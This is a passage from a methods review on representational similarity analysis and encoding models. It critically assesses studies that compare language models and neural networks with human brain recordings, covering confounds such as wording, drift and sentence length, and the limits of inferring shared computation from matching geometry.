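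Self-report also resembles the wording, and controlling for wording reduced the agreement between speech and self-report from 0.42 to 0.03 (these are Pearson correlations, while the earlier ones are Spearman). The score of 0.53 therefore doesn't show that speech recovers about half of the structure of people's symptoms. The control also lowers the ceiling. Applying the partial correlation formula to the reliabilities, we estimate a new ceiling of roughly 0.68, so noise can't explain why so little agreement is left.

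The second sample, of 86 people, gave less clear results. The same control reduced the agreement from 0.36 to 0.13, with a noise ceiling of roughly 0.56. With another embedding model, the controlled correlations were 0.12 in the first sample and −0.07 in the second. Lin's preregistered test, which used a stricter correction for wording, found no significant agreement in either sample. But in simulations with 189 people, that test detected strong symptom structure 94% of the time and moderate structure only 15% of the time. The study is good evidence that most of the apparent agreement comes from wording, but it can't rule out a moderate contribution from symptoms.

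Wording has this effect because similarly worded items score high on the same speech. Both questionnaires have an item about sleep, and the texts of these two items have a cosine similarity of 0.90. Anyone who talks about sleep scores high on both, whatever they say about it.

The same effect helps explain why the speech RDM is so reliable. Lin split the participants but used the same items in both halves, so structure due to wording appeared in both and counted as signal. Rewording the items and scoring the speech again would show how much of the 0.95 reliability depends on wording.

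These RDMs also contain no information about which answers belong to which person. When Lin randomly reassigned the questionnaires among participants, the agreement between the RDMs stayed the same, because the correlations among questionnaire items don't depend on whose interview each questionnaire is paired with. Lin also computed a depression score for each person with a model that judges whether speech supports or contradicts an item. These scores had a correlation of 0.54 with the questionnaire totals, compared with −0.15 to 0.14 in 95% of the reassignments. The speech therefore contained information about how distressed each person was, which comparing RDMs couldn't have shown.

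### Networks trained from different seeds

In *Individual differences among deep neural network models*, Mehrer, Spoerer and colleagues (2020) measured how much the seed alone can matter by training ten copies of an image classifier that differed only in their random starting weights. All ten were 84% to 86% accurate. They then compared the copies' RDMs for 1,000 images. The RDMs were very similar in the first layer, but in the last layer they shared on average only 44% of their variance, a correlation of about 0.66. Training on different images from the same categories made the copies diverge by a similar amount.

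The copies differed mostly in how they represented images within a category. When Mehrer and colleagues compared only the average representation of each category, the shared variance was 88%. This makes sense, because a classifier has to separate cats from trucks, but nothing in its training determines which cats should be close together. The 44% is for correlation distance, and Euclidean distance gave 74%.

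They also tested dropout, which randomly switches off some of a network's units and normally applies only during training. If dropout stays on afterwards, the network responds differently to the same image each time, much as responses vary in noisy brain recordings. Training with 60% dropout raised the shared variance in the last layer to 65%. Leaving dropout on after training and averaging ten RDMs per network raised the shared variance to 68%, so most of the disagreement remained.

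Mehrer and colleagues recommend treating networks like participants in an experiment and analysing groups of them. By the Spearman-Brown formula, if the RDMs of single copies of a network correlate at 0.66, the average of ten such RDMs has a reliability of about 0.95.

A stable RDM doesn't guarantee a stable match with the brain. In *Predictive and feedback signals differently shape the formation of language representations*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) scanned 102 adults as they began to learn a small artificial language. The researchers also trained two-layer transformers on the language, some to predict the next token and others to judge whether a sentence was grammatical, with ten seeds for each task. For each network, they mapped how well its RDM matched brain activity at every location.

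| Training task | Correlation between seeds' RDMs | Correlation between seeds' brain maps |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the next token | 0.71 | 0.86–0.87 |
| Judging grammaticality | 0.76–0.78 | 0.11–0.13 |

The networks that judged grammaticality had slightly more consistent RDMs, but their brain maps had little in common. This is possible because a match with the brain may depend on a small part of an RDM. If two RDMs correlate at 0.77, one could still correlate with a third at 0.3 and the other at −0.3. If these networks match the brain only weakly, their maps may also consist largely of chance variation. Researchers therefore have to repeat the whole analysis for each seed to find out whether a result depends on the seed.

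Training a large language model ten times is usually too expensive. Each of the 14 models in Vicidomini's study comes from a single training run, so we can't tell whether models from different families differ more than two runs of the same model would.

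## What comparisons of language models with brains show

Most of the evidence that language models resemble the human language system comes from encoding models, not RSA. An encoding model's score is the correlation between predicted and measured brain responses to sentences outside the training set. A high score can have several causes, some of which have little to do with language.

### The original claim

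In the best-known comparison, *The neural architecture of language* (2021), Schrimpf, Blank and colleagues compared 43 language models with fMRI and electrode recordings. In some datasets, the best transformers predicted brain responses nearly as well as the noise ceiling allowed. Models that were better at predicting the next word also tended to predict brain responses better. Schrimpf and colleagues took this as evidence that prediction shapes the human language system too.

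Much of the later debate concerns one of their datasets, which Pereira and colleagues had published in 2018. It contains fMRI responses to 627 sentences from 168 short passages on topics such as beekeeping. Nine people read 384 of the sentences, and six read the other 243. Each participant read each sentence three times. The usual noise ceiling for these data is a correlation of 0.32. This is an estimate of how well the brains of an unlimited number of other people would predict the responses in one person's voxels, extrapolated from the five people who read both sets.

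GPT2-xl, the best model in the 2021 comparison, reached a correlation of 0.35 in a later analysis. This is above the ceiling, possibly because the researchers fitted the regression separately for each person, which can produce scores above a between-subject ceiling. Reporting the best of the model's 48 layers also raises the score. A correlation of 0.35 explains only 12% of a voxel's variance, so a model near the ceiling matches the small part of the signal that people share.

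### Changing the sentences

In 2023, researchers tested which properties of the sentences produce this score. They fitted the regression with GPT2-xl's hidden states for the original sentences. They then gave the model altered versions of the held-out sentences and used the new hidden states to predict people's responses to the originals.

| What GPT2-xl received | Correlation with voxel responses |
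|---|---|
| Original sentence | 0.35 |
| One pair of neighbouring words swapped | 0.32 |
| Words in reverse order | 0.27 |
| Content words only | 0.28 |
| Nouns only | 0.21 |
| Function words only | 0.06 |
| Paraphrase | 0.31 |
| Another sentence from the same passage | 0.31 |
| Another sentence on the same topic | 0.11 |
| Random words | 0.03 |

Reversing the word order lowered the score by about 24%, while removing the content words lowered it by about 83%. The pattern was similar when the researchers also fitted the regression on altered sentences, so it doesn't arise just from fitting the regression on unaltered text. They concluded that word meaning contributes much more to the match than syntactic form.

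The test could detect an effect of word order, since even one swap lowered the score significantly. It was less able to detect whether the model and the brain both represent who did what to whom. A reader can usually guess what a scrambled sentence about beekeeping meant, because only one arrangement of its words is plausible. The role swaps that Fodor and colleagues used are a better test of whether both represent these roles.

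The score for swapping in another sentence from the same passage is too high because 54% of the sentences were left unchanged. The researchers swapped sentences only within the held-out fifth of the data, and these sentences had no others from their passage there to swap with. With half the data held out, only 17% were left unchanged, and the overall pattern was the same.

### Shuffled splits, sentence length and position

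Slow drift in fMRI signals could also explain part of the high score for sentences from the same passage. People read the sentences of a passage in order, so neighbouring sentences can produce similar measurements whatever their content. If researchers assign sentences to the training and test sets at random, nearly every test sentence has another sentence from its passage in the training set. With four-sentence passages and a fifth of the sentences held out, the probability is over 99%. A model whose representations distinguish passages by their vocabulary can then predict the drift. Scrambling a sentence doesn't change its vocabulary, so it would not remove this part of the score.

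In *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (2024), Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues tested the explanation on the three neural datasets from the 2021 study. With shuffled splits, a feature that encoded only how close stimuli were in time predicted brain activity better than the language models did, and it accounted for most of the variance the models explained. For their remaining analyses, they kept neighbouring stimuli on the same side of the split.

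They then examined untrained models, whose surprisingly high scores had suggested that the transformer architecture itself is brain-like. On the passage-reading data, untrained models explained nothing that sentence length and a sentence's position in its passage didn't already explain. For trained models, most of the score came from length, position and static word embeddings, with pronouns replaced by the nouns they referred to. Word senses and sentence structure added a little.

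The result for static embeddings makes the match weak evidence that language models and brains process sentences in similar ways. The match isn't spurious, though, because understanding words is part of understanding language. The small addition from context is also a conservative estimate. When static embeddings and contextual hidden states predict the same variance, this analysis attributes it to the static embeddings, even if the brain response depends on the word's meaning in context. With few participants and a low ceiling, a modest contribution from sentence structure would be hard to measure precisely.

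Hadidi and colleagues continued this work in 2025. According to Jia (2026), in *Heterogeneous Neural Predictivity from Language Models During Naturalistic Comprehension*, they showed that scores also depend strongly on how researchers extract a model's activations and whether they control for word rate, the number of words per unit of time. Word rate matters because a brain region may respond more when words arrive faster, whatever they mean.

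### Two audits with severe controls

Jia published two audits of such scores in 2026, *Do Language Models Align with Brains?* in May and a paper on heterogeneous predictivity in June. Both use the same three datasets. Brain Treebank has recordings from electrodes implanted in patients who watched films, and Podcast ECoG has similar recordings from patients who heard a podcast. MEG-MASC contains measurements of magnetic fields outside the head, taken while people listened to stories.

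The May audit includes six language models and the June audit eight. The largest has 1.7 billion parameters, about as many as GPT2-xl. Jia used regressions with blocked splits, which keep neighbouring moments together, and required each model to beat the best of several severe controls:

- random features with the same number of dimensions, or with the same tendency to change slowly over time
- features shifted in time, so that they no longer match the recording
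- features with their layer labels permuted
- features from text with shuffled words or blocks, reversed context, or a context that restarts at every sentence

In the May audit, none of the 414 predictive comparisons passed. Jia also tested whether a model's relations to the electrodes or sensors resembled those of a brain unit, and none of those 2,304 comparisons passed. RSA instead compares relations between stimuli. Further tests removed features such as word surprisal from the models and compared scores with brain-to-brain reliability. Jia classified all 146 final decisions as "control-explained".

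In the June audit, language models beat the controls on prediction in 67 of 432 summary comparisons: 38 in Brain Treebank, 29 in Podcast ECoG and none in MEG-MASC. Eighteen of the 67 used the models' embedding layers, which come before any processing of context. When Jia averaged over participants, the best control beat the language models in all three datasets.

### Could the audits have detected a real effect?

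The language models in the audits hardly predicted brain activity. In June, the average correlations per participant were 0.006 for Brain Treebank, −0.0001 for MEG-MASC and 0.003 for Podcast ECoG, and all three confidence intervals included zero. Of 11,232 raw scores, 5,541 (49%) were above zero, about what chance would give, though Jia calls positive prediction "widespread" on this basis. In May, only 35 of 414 raw scores (8%) were positive, which suggests that something in the procedure pushed scores below zero.

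Calling such results control-explained is misleading because the models barely predicted brain activity. A control explains a model's score if the model predicts brain activity well and the control does about as well.

Comparing each model with the best control also makes passing difficult. Suppose that a model and eight controls all produce equally noisy scores around the same average. The best control's expected score is then 1.4 standard deviations above that average, and the model will come first only one time in nine. One ninth of 432 is 48, so the 67 successes in June are not far above the number expected by chance, though this is only a rough guide because the comparisons share participants and recordings. Good models may also struggle to pass because some controls retain information about language. Features with shuffled words still contain the words, and features from the wrong layer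 come from the same model. Jia acknowledges that the controls can absorb variance related to language.

Jia added an artificial signal to simulated brain data to check that the tests could succeed. In June, the main example gave a predictive score of 0.987, much higher than any language model reaches with real recordings. This shows that the code works, but not that it can find a realistic effect. Jia also varied the strength of the signal, and the full set of tests detected it 80% of the time at a coefficient of 1.49. This coefficient has no direct equivalent in real data. If the simulated noise had a variance of 1, it would correspond to a correlation of 0.83 between signal and response, while the ceiling for the Pereira data is 0.32.

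Checks with real signals also suggest that the method is not very sensitive. People listening to a podcast should show responses to its loudness, and in the full-length podcast check the sound envelope passed in 6 of 8 recordings, but its median advantage over the best control was only 0.005. In Brain Treebank, word onset passed in 5 of 30 comparisons in the first tenth of a second and 4 of 30 in the next two tenths. If the method barely detects sound and word timing, it will probably miss a subtler effect of meaning. The June audit also summarised the electrode responses over a full second, during which a speaker usually says two or three words, so responses to different words may have blurred together.

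The recordings contain stable structure. When Jia treated one run of a brain recording as a model of another run, the profiles matched well in Brain Treebank and MEG-MASC. This comparison was easier, though, because the profiles only had to beat a version with the electrodes or sensors in shuffled order, not the severe controls used for the language models. In Podcast ECoG, profiles from different people beat the shuffled version only 50.5% of the time, so the profile test couldn't reliably detect a match even between two people's brains in that dataset.

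The audits are good evidence that a positive raw score isn't enough to claim that language models resemble brains. But because the procedure didn't first reproduce the predictions it was meant to explain, they are weak evidence that no resemblance exists.

### Models trained on proteins

Parra (2025), in *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language*, defended the earlier correlations against several objections. The study used the part of the Pereira data with six people and 243 sentences, and kept the most reliable tenth of the voxels in language-related regions. Its model table lists 16 transformers trained on text and 3 trained on protein sequences. After Parra divided the encoding scores by the ceiling of 0.32, the best model, OPT-2.7B, scored 0.65, which corresponds to a raw correlation of about 0.21.

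One objection is that a match could arise by accident because fMRI patterns have so many dimensions. Parra compressed each pattern from about 200,000 numbers to 50, which kept 75% to 80% of the variance, and the scores of the intact models did not change reliably. This answers the objection about dimensionality but not the one about drift, because the compression keeps the patterns that account for the most variance, and those probably include slow changes that affect many voxels at once.

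The protein models were trained to fill in missing parts of sequences, as BERT is with text. Given the English sentences, they scored 0.03 or less, while the weakest text model scored 0.23. The same procedure found clear effects for the text models, so the low scores aren't due to a lack of statistical power. A transformer therefore needs training on language to predict these responses well. However, a protein model has not learned English words, so its representations can't reflect that two sentences are both about bees. Averaged static embeddings can capture this kind of similarity, but Parra did not test them, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the score requires more than word meanings.

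Parra also set the models' positional encodings, which tell a transformer each word's position, to zero. Scores fell by up to 0.4, and Parra concluded that the match depends on structural information. This seems to conflict with the 2023 experiment, in which reversing the words lowered the score by about a quarter. But a network trained with positional encodings isn't built to work without them, so removing them may damage its representations of words as well as their order. Scrambling the input is the cleaner test of word order because it leaves the network intact.

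The study also compared geometry, using unbiased CKA between OPT-2.7B and each person's brain responses. CKA peaked at 0.61 to 0.87 in the last layers and was much lower without positional encodings. These values are surprisingly high for individual fMRI data. By the square-root rule for noise ceilings, a true score of 0.87 would require a reliability of at least 0.76 in the person's similarity matrix. Parra gives no separate ceiling for CKA. In an appendix regression that relates the study's measures to each other, CKA has a negative coefficient (−0.89), which is hard to reconcile with the conclusion that CKA confirms the encoding scores.

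Parra used ordinary five-fold splits and does not report keeping sentences from the same passage in the same fold or controlling for sentence length. The main objections from Feghhi and colleagues therefore still apply to the encoding scores, and those about length and words also apply to the CKA scores.

### The same concept in three formats

A match would be better evidence of shared meaning if it persisted when the format of the stimuli changed. Ryskina, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *Language models align with brain regions that represent concepts across modalities*, looked for such a match in another experiment from the Pereira dataset. Seventeen people were scanned while they thought about 180 concepts, such as "bird" and "emotion". They saw each concept's word in sentences, in clouds of related words, and next to pictures.

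For each voxel, Ryskina and colleagues averaged the responses to each concept within a format. This gave three lists of 180 numbers, one for each format. They defined the voxel's semantic consistency as the average correlation between the lists. Many people had consistent voxels in three regions of the left hemisphere, located in the temporal lobe, the inferior frontal lobe, and areas involved in vision on the underside of the brain.

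The study first fitted encoding models with 15 transformers, some trained only on text and others on text and images. Across 360 brain areas, an area's semantic consistency across formats correlated with how well the models predicted its responses, at 0.79 for sentences and 0.74 for word clouds. The correlation was only 0.17 for pictures, because visual areas responded predictably to images without being consistent across formats. In the ventral region, on the underside of the brain, prediction improved with a voxel's semantic consistency (0.33). It was unrelated to how strongly the voxel preferred sentences to strings of nonwords (0.01), so the models predicted activity well even where the brain showed no special response to language.

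A noisy voxel will look inconsistent and be hard to predict, whatever it represents, so differences in noise could produce a correlation between consistency and predictability. Ryskina and colleagues report that the trend across brain areas remained after they adjusted for a noise ceiling between participants.

For the RSA, the researchers averaged all the stimuli for each concept and compared 180 × 180 RDMs from the models and the brain. Every model scored significantly above a baseline with shuffled concepts in all three regions. Adding pictures to the text raised the scores of the vision-language models, most clearly in the ventral region. Neither larger models nor models trained to follow instructions did consistently better, although earlier encoding studies had found both trends.

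Both analyses have a lexical confound, because the concept's word was on the screen in every format, including next to the pictures. A voxel that responded to the word's length or spelling would count as semantically consistent. This is especially concerning for the ventral region, which is close to an area that responds to written words. Like any permutation test, the shuffled baseline can't rule out this confound. The concepts also include nouns, verbs and adverbs, so some of the agreement in RSA could reflect parts of speech.

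An RDM based on spelling and another based on static embeddings would help to separate these possibilities. The static-embedding RDM would be a demanding baseline because the experimenters chose the concepts by clustering static embeddings. If it accounted for the whole RSA score, the match would still concern meaning, but it would not require anything a transformer adds to word vectors.

### Captions and the visual cortex

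The participants in the July 2026 study by Bavaresco and colleagues saw only photographs, so printed words can't have caused the match between captions and brain activity. People wrote one set of captions, taken from the MS COCO dataset, and vision-language models wrote the other five. Five language models trained only on text then turned the captions into vectors.

The encoding models made significant predictions for at least 90% of the voxels in regions that respond selectively to faces, bodies or places. With human captions and Qwen3 Embedding, the average correlations were about 0.29 for faces, 0.34 for bodies and 0.32 for places. The best machine-written captions raised these to 0.31, 0.37 and 0.36. Features from vision models did only slightly better than the best captions. (The averages include only voxels with significant predictions and use the best layer for each voxel, so they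 are somewhat flattering.)

Machine-written captions may have scored higher because a single human caption is a noisy description of a picture. The researchers used one human caption per photograph, and when they averaged the vectors of all five available human captions, the score rose to about the level of the machine-written ones.

Text embedders, which have extra training to represent the meaning of whole texts, did better than models trained only to predict words. Bavaresco and colleagues therefore argue that a good representation of a caption's meaning helps predict brain activity. They also cite earlier work in which the meanings of individual words accounted for most of the prediction in visual areas, as in the experiment with altered sentences. All five of their language models were transformers, so their study doesn't show how well averaged static embeddings would have done.

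These results support the idea that language models capture how people represent the contents of a scene. They are weaker evidence about the language system. Vectors from a text model can predict activity in brain regions that process images, so accurate prediction in a language region doesn't by itself show that the model and the region process language alike.

### Where encoding models and RSA disagree

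Bavaresco and colleagues ran both methods on the same photographs, captions and brain regions, and the results differed in several ways.

| Question | Encoding models | RSA |
|---|---|---|
| How do the best captions compare with vision features? | Slightly worse | About as good |
| How do human captions do in place-selective regions, with Qwen3 Embedding? | Worse than machine-written ones | Better than four of the five machine-written sets |
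| Which layers of Qwen3 Embedding do best? | 26 to 29 | 24 for faces and bodies, 31 for places |

The second row shows the clearest conflict, because the choice of method reverses the ranking of the captions. But the reversal occurred only with Qwen3 Embedding. With the other language models, human captions scored among the worst on both methods. The RSA scores were also least reliable for place-selective regions, where some combinations of captions and models failed to reach significance in up to three of the eight participants.

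Noise is unlikely to explain the whole difference. After dividing by the noise ceilings, Bavaresco and colleagues still found lower RSA scores for places than for faces and bodies, although they attributed the differences between regions in the encoding results mainly to noise. A more likely reason is that the encoding model's regression can reweight the language model's dimensions, which plain RSA can't do. Information about places might be present in the middle layers but affect the distances between captions only in later ones. The encoding model would then detect it in earlier layers than RSA does.

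In the other studies, encoding and RSA gave the same result on whether there was a match, but little evidence about which model was best. Ryskina and colleagues found few differences between models with encoding, and attributed this to the method's flexible choice of layers and regression settings. They then used RSA to bring out differences, but again found no trend with model size.

For the language network, the largest contrast is between the encoding scores near the noise ceiling in the Pereira data and the RSA score of −0.045 for transformers within Fodor and colleagues' blocks of similar sentences. The difference in method may explain only part of this contrast. The Pereira sentences cover 48 topics, so a regression can score well by telling topics apart, which doesn't help within the blocks. Running both methods on the same role-swapped sentences, with every version of a base sentence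 on the same side of the train-test split, would separate the effect of the method from that of the sentences.

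## What a matching geometry implies about computation

If a language model's RSA score beats chance, remains high after controlling for wording and comes close to the noise ceiling, the model and the brain place these stimuli at similar relative distances. They may still respond to different properties of the stimuli, or use the same properties differently. Researchers have tested how much two systems with similar geometries can differ in these ways by building networks whose workings they already know.

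### Different features, same distances

One image network might encode only how shiny objects are, and another only their shape. The two networks' RDMs will match if objects with a similar shine also have similar shapes, as balloons and light bulbs do. *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis* (Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues, 2022) calls this a mimic effect. Shared words are one case, but any two properties that vary together in the stimuli can produce the effect.

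Their simplest demonstration uses points in a plane as inputs. In one system, the similarity of two points depends only on the distance between them, and in the other, only on the angle between them as seen from the origin. When the points cluster around (1, 8) and (8, 1), points in different clusters are far apart by both measures, and the two systems' similarity matrices correlate strongly. When the clusters are around (1, 1) and (8, 8), the correlation is low, because the centres are as far apart as before (9.9 units) but now lie in the same direction from the origin.

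The researchers then trained VGG-16, an image-recognition network, to sort small photographs into ten categories. They trained a second copy on photographs with one added pixel, whose position depended on the category. This copy learned to rely on the pixel alone, so it classified perfectly with the pixel and near chance without it. The distances between the ten pixel positions matched the distances between the categories in the first network, with a rank correlation above 0.9. When both networks received photographs with the pixel, their RDMs matched about as well as those of two normally trained networks. The match was much weaker when the distances between pixel positions were unrelated to the first network's category distances.

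Two further experiments compared networks with brain data. In the first, a network relied on small patches whose positions were chosen to match the RDM of monkey visual cortex. It matched the monkey data as well as a normally trained network did. In the second, the pixel positions followed the hierarchy of categories rather than brain data, so that, for example, pixels for living things were close to each other and far from those for objects. That network matched human visual cortex as well as a normally trained one did, while random positions gave a lower score.

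The brain comparisons are less convincing than the comparison between two networks, because the monkeys and people saw the original pictures, without the added patches or pixels. When the patch-trained networks also received the original pictures, they scored low against the monkeys. A standard RSA study, which gives both systems the same stimuli, would therefore have detected the difference.

Dujmović and colleagues think such errors are probable in practice, because properties like colour and texture often follow the same hierarchy as the categories. But they did not identify such a property in an existing dataset, and they acknowledge that they can't tell whether one explains any published result.

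On Edelman's view that representation is representation of similarities, two systems with matching RDMs could be said to have matching representations by definition. Even then, the match may hold for one set of stimuli and fail for another. It also does not show whether the visual system recognises objects by shine or by shape, which is often what researchers want to know.

### Features that take up little variance

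Two systems can also share some features and differ in others that hardly affect the distances. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network from an earlier study by the same researchers that learned to report two independent yes-or-no properties of its input. The easy property could be computed from a weighted sum of the inputs, while the hard one required a highly nonlinear calculation. The network reported both perfectly on new inputs, but in its last layer before the output, the easy property explained over 50% of the variance and the hard one only about 5%.

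RSA magnifies this imbalance. Suppose each property is true of half the stimuli. With squared Euclidean distances and a total variance of 1, a property with variance v adds 4v to the distance between two stimuli that differ in it, and nothing to the distance between two that don't. The easy property therefore adds 2 or 0, and the hard one 0.2 or 0. Across the cells of the RDM, these amounts have a variance of 1 for the easy property and 0.01 for the hard one, so a tenfold difference in variance in the network becomes a hundredfold difference in the RDM. If we ignore the rest of the network's variance, its RDM correlates at 0.995 with an RDM for the easy property alone and at 0.10 with one for the hard property alone. The RDM of a second network that couldn't compute the hard property would thus match the first network's RDM almost perfectly.

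Lampinen and colleagues found this pattern in trained networks. A network trained on both properties looked very similar to networks trained only on the easy one and very different from those trained only on the hard one. Standardising each unit helped with the dominant dimensions in BERT and GPT-2, but it is unlikely to solve this problem, because most units responded to the easy property. Even the units that carried information about the hard property usually responded more to the easy one.

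Part of the imbalance arises because networks tend to learn simple features first, and features learned first take up more variance. Training on the hard property first narrowed the gap. Features that are common in the training data also tend to take up more variance.

The other cause is that a nonlinear feature can have several quite different representations. A standard example is XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is on. Two networks can compute it with different pairs of units:

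| Inputs | Network 1: "only the first is on", "only the second is on" | Network 2: "at least one is on", "both are on" |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| 0, 1 | (0, 1) | (1, 0) |
| 1, 0 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| 1, 1 | (0, 0) | (1, 1) |

Both networks always give the right answer, Network 1 by adding its two units and Network 2 by subtracting its second unit from its first. Network 1 gives "both off" and "both on" the same representation, but they are the most distant pair in Network 2. The most distant pair in Network 1 likewise shares a representation in Network 2. The other four distances are 1 in both networks, so the two RDMs correlate at −1.

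Lampinen and colleagues found that networks trained only on a hard property did not look particularly similar to each other. When they trained networks on several properties at once, those that computed hard properties resembled each other less than they resembled networks that computed only easy ones.

If people represent a difficult feature in incompatible ways, that feature counts as noise in a noise ceiling based on agreement between people, and a model can reach the ceiling without representing the feature. Lampinen and colleagues cite a 2025 study of language comprehension in which people shared a few dimensions of brain activity, but most of the stable variance within each person was not shared.

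The match on easy features is still real, because the network uses them. Most of these experiments use small networks and artificial tasks. They show that two systems can have a high similarity score despite large differences in what they compute, but not how often this happens when researchers compare language models with brains.

### How neurons divide the work

A recording of brain or network activity is a table with a row for each stimulus and a column for each neuron. RSA compares the rows. Comparing the columns instead shows which neurons respond to the same stimuli, and thus whether the neurons form separate groups of specialists or vary gradually. Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, call a match between rows decoding alignment and a match between columns encoding alignment. (This use of "encoding" has nothing to do with encoding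 models.)

Two networks can have the same geometry but compute differently, because rotating a representation changes what each neuron does without changing any Euclidean distance. Suppose two stimuli produce the representations (1, 0) and (0, 1), so each neuron responds to one stimulus. A rotation by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). The second neuron now responds equally to both stimuli, and only the first distinguishes them, but the distance between the representations is still 1.41.

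Bertram and colleagues tested this in small networks trained to recognise handwritten digits. Half of the networks had an additional training objective that pulled together the responses of units with the same preferred digit. Each group included 20 training runs from different seeds, and both groups were about 98.5% accurate. The first three rows of the table give similarity to normally trained networks.

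| Measure | Normal training | Clustered units |
|---|---|---|
| RSA | 0.958 | 0.961 |
| CKA | 0.976 | 0.976 |
| Similarity in how units are organised | 0.958 | 0.502 |
| Accuracy on strongly blurred digits | 0.318 | 0.282 |
| Tendency of units for the same digit to connect (second layer) | 0.277 | 0.501 |

The third row uses the Gromov–Wasserstein distance, which is based on the pairing of units that best preserves the distances between units within each network. Part of the large drop in this row is expected, because the added objective trained the units to cluster. The connections provide more independent evidence that the networks work differently. The difference in robustness to blur is statistically significant but small.

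Bertram and colleagues tested RSA and CKA on neural data from mouse retina, primary visual cortex, and five cortical areas in recordings from the Allen Institute. From each population of neurons, they selected some subsets that were spread across all response types and others that came from a few tight clusters. In nearly all datasets, both kinds of subset had near-perfect RSA and CKA scores against the full population. Even a random 5% of the neurons was usually enough to produce such scores.

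These results are less surprising given that a distance between two stimuli is a sum over neurons, which a sample of neurons can estimate well. The subsets also came from the populations they were compared with, so the test doesn't show that two separate brains could match this well with different kinds of neurons. More worryingly, RSA can miss a loss of information that a simple classifier detects, even though both compare the same rows. For gratings shown to mice, a nearest-neighbour classifier's accuracy fell from 0.80 with the spread-out neurons to 0.20 with the clustered ones.

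### What later layers do with a representation

RSA on one layer also can't show how the rest of the network uses that layer. Two networks could be identical up to their last layer, where one reports whether a picture contains a dog and the other whether it was taken indoors. Their representations in any earlier layer are the same for every picture, so their RSA score there is 1.

*The Geometry of Updates* (Sweeney, 2026) proves a related result about learning. For any score that depends only on two sets of representations of the same inputs, such as RSA or CKA, there are two tasks with identical representations for which training would change the output layer in completely unrelated ways. The score can't distinguish this pair from a task compared with itself, because the representations are identical.

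The proof relies on how an output layer learns. For each example, the gradient, which determines how training changes the layer's weights, is the product of the incoming activity a and the output error e. If a′ and e′ are the activity and error for an example from another task, the two gradients have the inner product

(a · a′)(e · e′).

Suppose the output layer has four units, for "dog", "cat", "indoors" and "outdoors". One task uses only the first two units, and the other uses only the last two. If the network is undecided on both tasks, typical errors are (0.5, −0.5, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0.5, −0.5). Their inner product e · e′ is 0, so the gradients are at right angles even when a and a′ are identical.

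The theorem is mathematically simple and concerns only the output layer. It shows that a representation-only score can fail, but it doesn't show that it usually does. Sweeney also tested the idea on language models by predicting which source of training data would best prepare a model for a new task. In one setting, the tasks used the same prompt but different words as labels, so the activity was identical across tasks. Choosing by activity similarity found the best source 20% of the time, no better than chance, while a method that also used the errors found it 66.7% of the time. But across 100 ordinary text domains with Llama 3.1 8B, activity similarity was competitive with that method.

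### When hard tasks force a match

These examples show that two networks can differ despite a high score. In *Contravariance Theory*, Yamins and Nayebi (2026) argue that two networks can't differ much if the task is hard enough. The harder a task is, the fewer ways a network of a given size can solve it, so any two solutions are more likely to resemble each other.

The paper's first theorem starts from weak alignment, where a linear transformation plus a shift turns one network's activity into the other's for every input in the task, without losing information. Strong alignment means that individual units match, apart from their order and scale. If two networks are weakly aligned at two neighbouring layers, then every unit in the earlier layer that the task really uses has a matching unit in the other network.

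The theorem covers networks with common types of unit such as the ReLU, which outputs its input if that input is positive and 0 otherwise. The network's response therefore bends where a ReLU unit's input crosses zero. A linear transformation can stretch or rotate the response, but it can't create or remove a bend. For the next layers to be weakly aligned too, both networks must bend at the same inputs, so their individual units must correspond.

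The guarantee depends on what share of a layer's units the task requires. If a layer has 100 units, and no network of this kind could solve the task with fewer than 80 useful units in that layer, at least 80% of the units must match. If the layer has 1,000 units and the task still requires only 80, the guarantee falls to 8%. Other theorems in the paper show that, under similar conditions, weak alignment at the last layer implies weak alignment at earlier layers. The paper also extends the results to approximate alignment.

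Yamins and Nayebi conclude that for hard tasks the choice of similarity measure matters little, and that convergence between brains and networks is probably inevitable. This helps answer the objection from Bertram and colleagues, because digit recognition is an easy task, for which the theory allows many ways to organise the units. Whether the theory applies to language models depends on how close they are to the smallest network that could do their task. Timkey and van Schijndel could set the dominant dimensions in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet to zero with little effect on predictions, which suggests that at least some units in those models are not essential.

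The theory is less helpful against the argument about variance, because it assumes weak alignment, which is a much stronger assumption than a high RSA score. If two networks' Euclidean distances are exactly proportional for every pair of inputs, a rotation, a rescaling and a shift turn one representation into the other, so the networks are weakly aligned. But in the earlier example, two networks had an RSA score of 0.995 even though one lacked the hard property entirely, so no linear transformation of its representation could recover that property.

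### Stimuli that separate the explanations

Another reply is to choose better stimuli. If two networks match only because shine and shape vary together in the stimuli, their score should fall on a set that includes shiny and dull objects of every shape. Dujmović and colleagues recommend testing on a wider range of datasets, running controlled experiments, and using "controversial" stimuli, for which the competing models make different predictions. Fodor and colleagues apply the same idea to language with their role-swapped sentences.

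A high score on stimuli chosen to separate correlated properties is much better evidence than one on a convenient sample. But researchers can only separate properties they have thought of, and natural pictures and sentences have many. A wider range of stimuli helps with the properties they have missed, because two properties that vary together in one dataset may not in another.

Separating features doesn't by itself solve the problem of variance, since the easy and hard properties in that experiment were already independent. Holding the easy property constant can help. If all the stimuli share it, it adds nothing to any distance, and the hard property accounts for a larger share of what remains. Fodor and colleagues held topic constant by comparing sentences within blocks.

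### Does RSA pick the right model?

Researchers often only need to know which of several models is closest to the truth. In *Is Representational Similarity Analysis Reliable?*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) simulated this choice by generating data from a known model and checking whether RSA and regression could identify that model.

In the first version of the study, from November 2025, regression beat RSA almost everywhere, but the data always came from a linear regression, which favours regression. The study also compared separately generated datasets with stronger and weaker effects, instead of testing whether each method could identify which of two models had produced a given dataset. In a revised version, which treats these as separate questions, no method always wins. The rival model was the true one with some of its features replaced, and guessing between the two would be right half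 the time.

| How the simulated responses arose | Regression correct | RSA correct |
|---|---|---|
| A weighted sum of the features | 94.2% | 91.6% (Pearson), 85.3% (Spearman) |
| Distances between stimuli, passed through an S-shaped function | 95.9% | 99.0–99.3% |
| 121 voxels with independent noise | 92.3% | 91.4% |
| 121 voxels with noise shared between neighbours | 86.5% | 88.2% |

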